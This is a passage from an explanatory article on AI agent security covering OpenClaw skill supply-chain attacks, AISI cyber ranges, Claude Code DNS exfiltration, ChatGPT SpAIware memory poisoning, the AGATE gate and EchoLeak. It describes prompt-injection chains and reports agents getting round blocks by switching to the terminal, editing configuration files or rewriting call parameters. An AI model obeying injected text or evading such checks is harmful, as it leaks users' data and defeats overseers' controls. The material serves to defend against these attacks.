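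Separating data from instructions improved least, by under nine points. The choice of model also had a large effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 let through about a fifth of the attacks on all three platforms. SeClaw cut that rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed more injected instructions on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. So an old control that works the same for every program may work differently for each model when the defence depends partly on the model's judgment.

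### Skills as a supply chain problem

OpenClaw loads a skill's text into the model's context and gives it the same trust as the owner's instructions. Some skills also include scripts or plugins. Installing a skill from a stranger is therefore a supply chain risk, like installing a package from a public software repository.

Attackers exploited it within weeks. Ristig and Hill report that attackers in a campaign known as ClawHavoc uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills to ClawHub, many disguised as trading bots or coding tools, and that some became among the most downloaded there. Once installed, such skills could plant data-stealing software. Software repositories have three established defences against this kind of attack, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Clawed and Dangerous* that research on agents has so far made little use of them.

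Code signing lets the installer verify who published a skill and whether anyone altered it afterwards. It catches a tampered copy of a trusted skill, but an attacker can sign a malicious skill of their own. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw's settings also let users switch off signature checks for plugins.

Skills can be checked for harmful content and careless code before users install them. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the scanning service VirusTotal now checks every skill published on ClawHub and blocks known malicious ones. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community skills. Poorly designed checks can miss risky code, though. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own auditing tool looked for a risky command called `eval` but recognised only one way of writing it.

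Sandboxing assumes that some bad code will get through. IronClaw starts each untrusted tool with no permissions and supplies credentials from outside, so the tool's code never handles them. This would have contained much of the data-stealing software.

A skill can also do harm without malicious code. For example, its text might tell the agent to copy the project's settings file to a "backup" address before formatting a report. The signature would be valid because nobody altered the text. A malware scanner would find no malware, and a human reviewer may take the sentence for a real backup step. A sandbox around the skill's code would not prevent the copy, because the agent makes it with its own tools and permissions. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, warns that conventional controls struggle to recognise harmful logic when it is written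 as instructions.

Such text has no formal grammar for a filter to rely on, which also made EchoLeak possible, where an AI assistant treated an email as an instruction. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop an agent from following a malicious skill, because the user installed the skill for the agent to follow.

SafeClawArena found that attacks through a skill's prose succeeded 28 percentage points less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. Attacks through a skill's code succeeded 66 points less often, mostly because SeClaw does not load the plugins. Following instructions more closely can also make an agent less safe. In a set of 20 tasks on NemoClaw, the user asked the agent to run a helper script that came with a skill and contained hidden malicious code. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the script in eight tasks where GPT-5.4 declined.

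Giving each skill its own permissions would limit the damage from its written instructions as well as its code. Pirch and colleagues suggest that a weather skill, for example, should have no access to private email. To enforce this, the harness must trace each tool call to the skill that led to it, which it cannot do when all skills share one context. They propose running each skill in a fresh context with its own narrow permissions. None of the four agents they tested does this.

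### Who stopped 900 attacks

If a harmful instruction reaches the agent, the model can refuse it or the software around the model can block it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) measured how often each happened. Han calls the study's three attack methods "skills", but they were the attacker's own scripts and did not come from a marketplace. The attacker sent them through A2A, a protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another, using a valid login.

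Each method was meant to make the target install a small program that would accept commands directly from the attacker. The first planted a malicious tool, the second was disguised as a request to repair a script, and the third spread the work over several steps. Han tried them on OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and another agent, Hermes, each with five Chinese models, and repeated every combination 20 times.

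| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The agent software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| Neither stopped the attack | 243 | 27.0% |

The software could block an attack only after the model had gone along with it, which happened 325 times. It stopped about a quarter of those attempts. The recordings show that it did not stop more because its checks did not cover every route, so they fell short of complete mediation. When Hermes's file tool refused to write to a protected place, the model often used the terminal instead, and when OpenClaw's command list blocked an action, the model edited the configuration file. The checks held where they did cover the route. With one model, OpenClaw blocked all 20 attempts of the script-repair attack after the model had complied every time.

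Attacks succeeded in 12% of the tests on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. Hermes adds a warning to incoming tasks that the sender is untrusted, while OpenClaw only labels the message as having come through A2A. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording in one combination, the success rate rose from 0% to 60%. The warning helped, but it works by influencing the model, which sometimes refused and sometimes complied when given identical inputs.

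Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so the 27% figure does not estimate the risk to a typical user. The attacker also began with a valid login, and none of the agents restricted what a logged-in peer could ask for. Such a restriction is a standard access control and might have stopped many of the attacks before they reached the model.

### Verdict

OpenClaw's flaws are mostly **unchanged** from classical cybersecurity. Authentication, permanent sender identities, narrow credentials and sandboxing work for it as they do for other software. The exception is a skill whose written instructions cause the harm. This flaw is **newly structured** because signing, malware scanning and sandboxing of the skill's code are all designed for dangers in code. Sandboxing the whole agent still limits the damage, but it doesn't prevent harm the agent can do with the permissions it needs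 for its work.

The maintainers have to repair the code and ship safe defaults, and ClawHub has to vet what it distributes. Anyone who runs OpenClaw has to install the updates, keep the gateway off the public internet, and decide which skills and credentials the agent gets.

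## AI attackers on a simulated company network

Agents can also be the attackers. Their target is usually an ordinary network with no AI in it, protected by controls meant to keep out human intruders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far agents get against such networks without human help.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include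 exploring the network, obtaining credentials and moving from machine to machine. The agent runs in a simple loop with standard security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By summer, the strongest American models got most of the way through the range on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart CAISI.

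| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June) | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models (by July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. In these tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models that were four to seven months older.

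A full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. None of the four models finished the range, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers planted a route to the database. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The result does not show whether the model could have got in from outside or succeeded against a well-defended company.

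The missing alarms matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an agent finishes one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is about 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. On the range, a failed attempt costs only tokens. In a company that watches its network, every failure gives somebody a chance to notice the intruder and close the way in, and the later attempts then have worse odds. Alarms that a single careful human might avoid are therefore more useful against a cheap agent that makes many attempts, provided that someone responds to them.

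AISI and CAISI also switched off the safeguards of the closed US models to measure the most those models can do. A criminal using the public versions would first have to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on security. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines automatically looks for attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not deliberately include an attack path. The agent had no login credentials,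 and its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault.

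The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. This suggests that the stronger controls stopped a model that could handle a weakly defended network, but did not stop its successors.

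Zero Energy had no people or AI systems responding to alerts, one built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked any updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they in effect began inside the network. The next version will test starting inside and outside the network separately. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

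Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one suite of tests on real software, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult tier.

### What changes and what does not

Time, price, the number of attempts and the skill an attacker needs have all changed. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but the test tasks, at up to 12 hours, were too short to measure by how much.

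Agents do not tire, and an attacker can run as many copies as the budget allows. Someone who could work through one network in 20 hours can now direct agents at many networks at once.

Attackers also need less skill, because the software around the model can make up for much of what the model or its operator lacks. The consulting firm Booz Allen tried 18 models on a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through. But the 15th-ranked model matched the leader once Booz Allen added an attack harness to it, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

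Attacks outside the laboratory fit this pattern. The Brazilian newspaper O Liberal reported in *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine agent software made for security testing with cheap open models, or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. Some victims lost services and others suffered intrusions. None of the vulnerabilities was new, but the NCSC found that the attacks were faster and more persistent, at low cost.

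Attackers' entry methods are also mostly old. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or flaws in remote services. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, though not "because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

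Zero Energy complicates this a little. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models devised new techniques there, and AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. But skilled human attackers also devise new techniques, and defenders have long limited the damage by separating systems, restricting accounts and watching for intruders. These controls do not depend on knowing the technique beforehand.

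After Zero Energy, Haigh advised taking systems off the internet where they don't need it, protecting administrator accounts, monitoring continuously, keeping tested backups and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch. He acknowledged that none of this is new but said that "what is new is the urgency", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence as models find more vulnerabilities.

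### Why monthly patching stops working

Many organisations install updates once a month, because an untested update can break something and testing takes time. This schedule works as long as attackers need more than a month to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack.

Suppose a company installs all updates on the first of each month. A supplier publishes a fix on 3 March, and the company installs it 29 days later, on 1 April. Attackers who need 40 days to build an attack from the published fix are too late. Those who need ten days can use the attack for 19 days, and those who need one day can use it for 28.

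The average over many updates follows from the same reasoning. Let *P* be the number of days between patch rounds and *T* the number of days attackers need. If suppliers publish fixes at random times, the wait for the next round is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *P* days, and attackers can use whatever part of the wait exceeds *T*. For *T* smaller than *P*, the average opening per flaw is

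$$\frac{(P-T)^2}{2P}$$

and for larger *T* it is zero.

| Patch rounds | Attack ready in 40 days | 10 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0 days | 6.7 days | 14.0 days | 15.0 days |
| Every 7 days | 0 days | 0 days | 2.6 days | 3.5 days |
| Every day | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 11 hours |

Monthly patching already fails when attackers need only a day to exploit a flaw, and cutting that time to an hour makes it little worse. The cut matters more to a company that patches daily, because it gives attackers an average window of 11 hours where they previously had none.

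The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack had shrunk to days and that AI might cut it to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. Haigh now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Faster patching does not help when attackers find a flaw before a fix exists, as they sometimes do.

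The number of patches is growing as well. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, Krebs on Security reported. By mid-November, organisations that track software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Administrators can safely leave most flaws for later if they can tell which ones attackers will choose.

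Even a company that patches within an hour has to wait for the software's maintainers to publish a fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine covered in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a fix. Some of the reports may have been too recent for a fix, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who don't have more time to write fixes when a model finds flaws faster.

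### Defenders gain too

The same models can find a company's weaknesses before an attacker does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used them to look for configuration errors in the institute's own research platform. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC see uses for them in hardening systems and detecting threats.

*When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trials in its own cyber defence, found that results depended more on how teams used a model than on which model they chose. Teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. Agents produced possible findings far faster than staff could check them, and poorly planned runs gave stretched security teams more work. Defenders who lack the staff to check the findings may therefore gain little.

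Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is hard to measure, because the result depends on what counts as a successful defence. In 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered agents in 23 attack and defence contests, where the agents had to break into the opponent's machines and protect their own. The agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities but gained initial access in only 28.3% of cases. On these figures alone, AI appears to help defenders more.

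The first figure, however, counted a patch as a success even if it broke the service or an intruder got in another way. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service available, and to 15.2% when they had to keep out every intruder. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

The stricter criteria are closer to a real defender's job, which is to keep services running and close every way in, since an attacker needs only one. The attackers' figure is generous too, because initial access is only the beginning of an attack, as the 32 steps of The Last Ones show. With only 23 contests, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal. Still, the contests give no good reason to expect that agents will favour defenders without further effort.

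### Verdict

Attacks by AI agents on ordinary networks are **amplified**. They mostly exploit old weaknesses, and patching, narrow permissions, separate networks, strong authentication, and monitoring by people who can respond still work against them. Zero Energy shows that good configuration alone may not stop the newest models, but it did not test a network with an active security team.

Faster patching does not protect against flaws with no fix yet, attacks on systems too old to update, or attacks made between a fix's release and its installation. Organisations have to shorten that period and expose less to the internet. Software suppliers and maintainers have to write the fixes, and those who report flaws in bulk can help by including tested patches. Developers of closed models can restrict and monitor attackers' use of them. Developers lose that control once they release a model's weights,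 and network owners then have to rely on their own defences.

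## Claude Code and SpAIware: harm from steps that were each allowed

In AISI's tests, agents had to get past a network's controls to reach their goal. An attacker can also steal data through an agent without breaking any control, by getting it to combine actions that its maker allows. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who runs the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both companies have since closed the routes he used to extract the data.

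### A secret inside a network address

Claude Code works in a developer's project folder, where it can read files and run shell commands. The version that Rehberger tested in May 2025 could read project files without asking, but it needed the developer's approval to run most commands. Anthropic had exempted a list of commands it considered safe, including ping, which checks whether another computer responds.

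To find a computer by name, ping first looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it and read every name that people look up there, including any password contained in a name.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger put an instruction into a source code file. Claude Code treated the text as an instruction, just as an AI assistant did with an email in the EchoLeak case, and took three steps in response.

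| Step | Why it was allowed | State of the session |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the source file | Reading project files needed no approval | Untrusted text has entered |
| It takes an access key from a settings file | Reading project files needed no approval | The session also holds a secret |
| It runs ping on an address that contains the key | Ping was on the exempt list | **Stop here:** a secret is about to leave for an address that untrusted text supplied |

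Each step is routine in software development. A check that kept a record of the first two steps could have used that record as grounds to block the third. The model itself was a partial safeguard. It refused Rehberger's first, direct requests but complied once he disguised their purpose.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. He had proposed removing ping and three similar commands from the list of commands exempt from human approval. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and classes it as command injection, a category much older than language models.

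A better rule for the single command would therefore have stopped this attack too. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest letting such commands contact only trusted domains or ones the user has approved. But it is difficult to get every such rule right. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's tool for fetching web pages had blanket approval for huggingface.co, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. The affected versions begin with 0.2.54, so this flaw already existed when Anthropic fixed the first one in version 1.0.4.

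### A document that wrote to memory

ChatGPT can save notes about its user and add them to later conversations. Rehberger called his attack on this feature SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* lists the steps of the attack on the macOS app.

| Step | Why it was allowed | State |
|---|---|---|
| The user has ChatGPT read a web page or document with the attacker's text in it | This is ordinary use | Untrusted text has entered |
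| ChatGPT saves an instruction from that text to memory | Saving needed no approval | **First stop:** untrusted text is about to become a lasting instruction |
| The user starts a new conversation, and the app adds the memory to the model's input | The feature exists for this | An outsider's instruction sits beside a private conversation |
| ChatGPT's reply includes an image whose web address contains the user's words | Replies may include images | Private text is now part of an address |
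| The app loads the image from the attacker's server | The app loaded images automatically | **Second stop:** private text is about to leave for an unknown server |

The image could be invisible, and the leak continued in every later conversation. The user did not have to open the malicious page again.

OpenAI had known about the image route since April 2023. In December 2023 it added a check on image addresses, but the check ran in the app itself, and at first only the web version had it. The macOS and Android apps still lacked it in 2024. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He demonstrated the whole attack chain in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

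The repair blocked only the last step. Web pages could still write to ChatGPT's memory at the time, so an attacker could plant false information or slant its advice. Nelson reports in *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection* that the security firm Radware later built another attack, ZombieAgent, which uses ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services to make injections last longer and spread further.

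### How memory poisoning compares with older footholds

SpAIware resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker posts a comment containing a script, the site saves it, and every later visitor's browser runs it. Web developers prevent this by encoding comments so that browsers display them as plain text. Memories, like other text that a model reads, lack the formal grammar that encoding requires. They are also supposed to affect the assistant's behaviour. A note that the user prefers short answers would be useless if the model ignored it.

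Malware often survives a restart by adding itself to the list of programs that start automatically. Administrators look for it by comparing that list with what they installed. Rehberger advised ChatGPT's users to review their saved memories and delete suspicious ones. Memories are harder to check than a list of programs, because ChatGPT regularly adds entries itself and a malicious one can look like an ordinary preference.

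Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, compares memory poisoning to time-delayed SQL injection, except that memory poisoning has no limit on the delay and no telltale syntax. In Chu's example, a customer sends a support agent a receipt with tiny text telling the agent to remember that this customer's refunds over $500 need no verification. Six weeks later, the agent handles a new request, retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The first log records a routine ticket and the second a routine refund. An investigator would need a record that connects the saved note to the receipt.

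Defences can check memories before an agent saves or uses them. Chu reports that A-MemGuard, which requires several sources to agree before it accepts a memory, stopped more than 95% of attacks while cutting throughput by about 15%. Researchers at Princeton describe a defence that reduced successful memory injections to about 2% on simpler tasks, though they doubt it would remain effective on complex ones. Chu found no benchmark among 116 papers for attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another, so these results are hard to compare. SafeClawArena fills part of this gap by testing whether a planted instruction survives a restart.

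### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* checks eleven attacks on agents, including these two, against five classical principles: least privilege, complete mediation, a tamper-proof trusted computing base, secure information flow, and allowance for human error. It marks secure information flow as violated in all eleven. The table below lists the other principles it marks as violated.

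| Attack | What the attacker's text led to | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails hidden in a link that the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A public link to the agent's files | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT, SpAIware | Conversations sent out through images | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings to permit the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
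| DeepSeek | A script in the user's browser stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The agent's output contained control codes that the terminal executed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details pasted into the attacker's page | Human error |
| Devin, secret leaks | Stored secrets sent out by shell or browser | Least privilege |
| Cursor, AgentFlayer | A support ticket led to leaked credentials | Least privilege |
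| Claude Code | An access key sent out through DNS | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | The agent pasted a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |

The paper's written analysis lists violations that its table omits in two rows. For SpAIware, it adds least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request required it. For Cursor, it adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. The count for least privilege is therefore six or seven, and the counts for the other principles are also approximate. SpAIware arguably violated complete mediation too, since one version of the app checked image addresses and others didn't.

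The result for information flow partly reflects which attacks were selected. Ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog, and most of them steal data. The analysis also applies the principle broadly. In one Devin case, it counts accepting instructions from an unknown source as a violation, which happens in every prompt injection. The table is therefore not evidence of how often each principle fails in practice, but it does show that least privilege alone would not have stopped several of the attacks, because access control treats reading a file and using the network as separate permissions.

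### Leaving out one of three ingredients

A designer can avoid the problem by not giving one agent everything such an attack needs. The best-known version of this idea comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes things or communicates externally. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's and also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as deleting files. Meta took the idea from a rule for Chromium, the open-source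 browser behind Chrome. Under that rule, programmers should not combine all three of untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Claude Code and ChatGPT both had all three ingredients. Without outside communication, the access key would have stayed on the developer's machine even after the model followed the attacker's text. The rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising that text as malicious.

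SpAIware shows, however, that counting the properties session by session can miss untrusted content. In a later conversation the user may not open any outside document, so the agent seems to have only two of the three properties, but its memory still contains untrusted content from an earlier session. The rule holds for such an agent only if its designers count memory, or at least the memories that came from outside, as untrusted input.

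But many useful agents need all three. Meta's example is an email assistant that summarises messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox for context and sends replies. If it cannot send, the user has to send every draft by hand, and if it cannot read strangers' mail, it misses much of what the user wants summarised.

In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback for coding agents when they tested a lock that depends only on whether untrusted content has entered the session. The lock rejected ten of 12 legitimate workflows that began with a bug report or similar request. Reading such reports is a normal part of a coding agent's job, so the lock would make the agent nearly useless for that job.

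Where a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval. Frequent approval requests wear users down, and exempt lists like the one in Claude Code can reduce their number. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a model assesses the agent's actions, the default on several plans. Auto mode spares users many decisions but makes the check probabilistic again.

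### Checking where the data came from

A more selective approach lets the agent keep all three properties and blocks only the harmful combinations. CaMeL and FIDES do this by enforcing rules outside the model. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can be added to existing agent software without changing its code.

AGATE runs in the harness and makes two separate checks on each tool call that crosses a protected boundary. The first checks whether someone with authority allowed the call. Permission comes only from the operator's settings or a real approval event in the software, so a document's claim that the user has already agreed has no effect. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

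The second question is where the data in the call came from. When the agent reads a file or a web page, AGATE stores fingerprints of overlapping 12-character pieces of its text, along with the file's path. When the agent later tries to send something out, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with the stored fingerprints and applies the operator's rules on which sources may go where. It also holds changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator approves them. No language model takes part in these decisions.

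The researchers compiled 153 records of attack chains they ran on agents. These records describe how agents behave under attack, mostly without AGATE, and do not measure how many attacks AGATE blocks. When the attack's purpose was visible in the text, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. When the researchers gave the attack routine wording and hid its structure in the files, agents carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in nine. The two sets used different tasks and scoring, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The results are still consistent with models refusing mainly when a single step looks suspicious.

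For AGATE itself, the most informative tests are 12 simulated business tasks, such as issuing refunds and cleaning up a mailbox. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the call the researchers were watching for in two of the 12 tasks. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, the agent made it in all 12. The two platforms also differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to AGATE.

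One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message to the right recipient, and the other was a real bypass. In the bypass, a forged note in memory claimed that the user had authorised permanent deletion of emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the parameters and its second call got through. Text matching works only while the text stays recognisable, so it fails when a secret is translated or paraphrased. The version under test also could not decode encoded data.

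AGATE also interfered with harmless work, refusing eight actions across six of 11 ordinary file-processing tasks. Five refusals occurred because the agent legitimately reused text it had just read, and two because files happened to share a name. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The researchers also rebuilt the data flow of the Claude Code attack with a harmless tool. Without AGATE, agents on both platforms put the secret value into the network address. They explain how AGATE's second check would match that value and block the call, but they did not run this test with AGATE on.

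### The case that these are old problems

Hegelich and colleagues argue that such attacks are not new, and that many serious failures of coding agents are classical operating system and software problems, "accelerated by agentic tool chaining". They list ten old techniques, such as escaping from a permitted folder, abusing a permitted program's options, and planting a script that runs again in later sessions, and match each with an old requirement that prevents it. For leaked credentials and poisoned workspaces, that requirement includes information flow control.

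The Claude Code attack fits this description well. jmason.ie's *Claude Code* (2025), a practitioner's short comment on the attack, calls it a "good ol' exfiltration-via-DNS attack". The comment also traces the injection to a mistake telephone companies made some 60 years ago, when they sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who could play the right tone could control the network.

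Chen and colleagues reply that agents are fundamentally different because a model chooses the sequence of actions while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. In their example, a developer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, and one report contains hidden instructions to copy the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so each action is ordinary and the logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls.

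An experiment by Hegelich and colleagues helps settle part of the dispute. They built 12 five-stage attacks and tried to stop them with a policy that judged each action separately. Even though they assumed an ideal policy for each task, it missed four attacks. Their own system, which applies information flow control to files and sessions across all the steps, stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 legitimate workflows.

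They designed both the system and the tests, and 12 attacks is a small number. A system that missed one attack in five would still have about a 7% chance of stopping all 12. But the four misses show that controls on single actions can fail even when each decision is correct by its own standard. Hegelich and colleagues are right that the techniques and the remedy are old. However, the remedy has to cover the whole sequence of actions, and most agents were released with controls that judge one action at a time.

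### Verdict

Both attacks are **composed**. The agents were allowed to read the file, look up the address, save the memory and load the image, and the harm came from combining these steps. The overly broad exempt list and the missing image check were ordinary mistakes, and ordinary repairs closed those two openings.

Information flow control still works in a simple form, which limits where an agent may send data once it holds both secrets and untrusted text. This does not stop leaks of data that the agent has reworded, or leaks through approved destinations that attackers can also use. Strict versions also block a lot of legitimate work.

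Makers of agents have to apply these limits in every version of their product, and ask the user before the agent saves outside text as a memory. Companies that deploy agents have to restrict outgoing connections. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also tells these companies' security teams to check whom an agent is acting for, because a valid login does not show which actions are authorised. Users can review saved memories, but few will recognise a malicious one.

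## EchoLeak: an email that an AI assistant treated as an instruction

Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code and ChatGPT began when the model followed text that an outsider had written. The fixes closed the routes the data had taken out, but the model could still mistake outside text for an instruction. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on the same mistake. Developers have since made it much rarer, but nobody has eliminated it.

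Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what it finds to the model's input. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee.

### One email and no clicks

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025) explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker sent an ordinary text email whose instructions seemed meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email. The email was also long and written as a guide to everyday matters such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

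Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about one of these matters. Copilot then placed the email in the model's input, next to the employee's own documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

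Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. The Copilot page also allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, but a Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address on request, including the attacker's.

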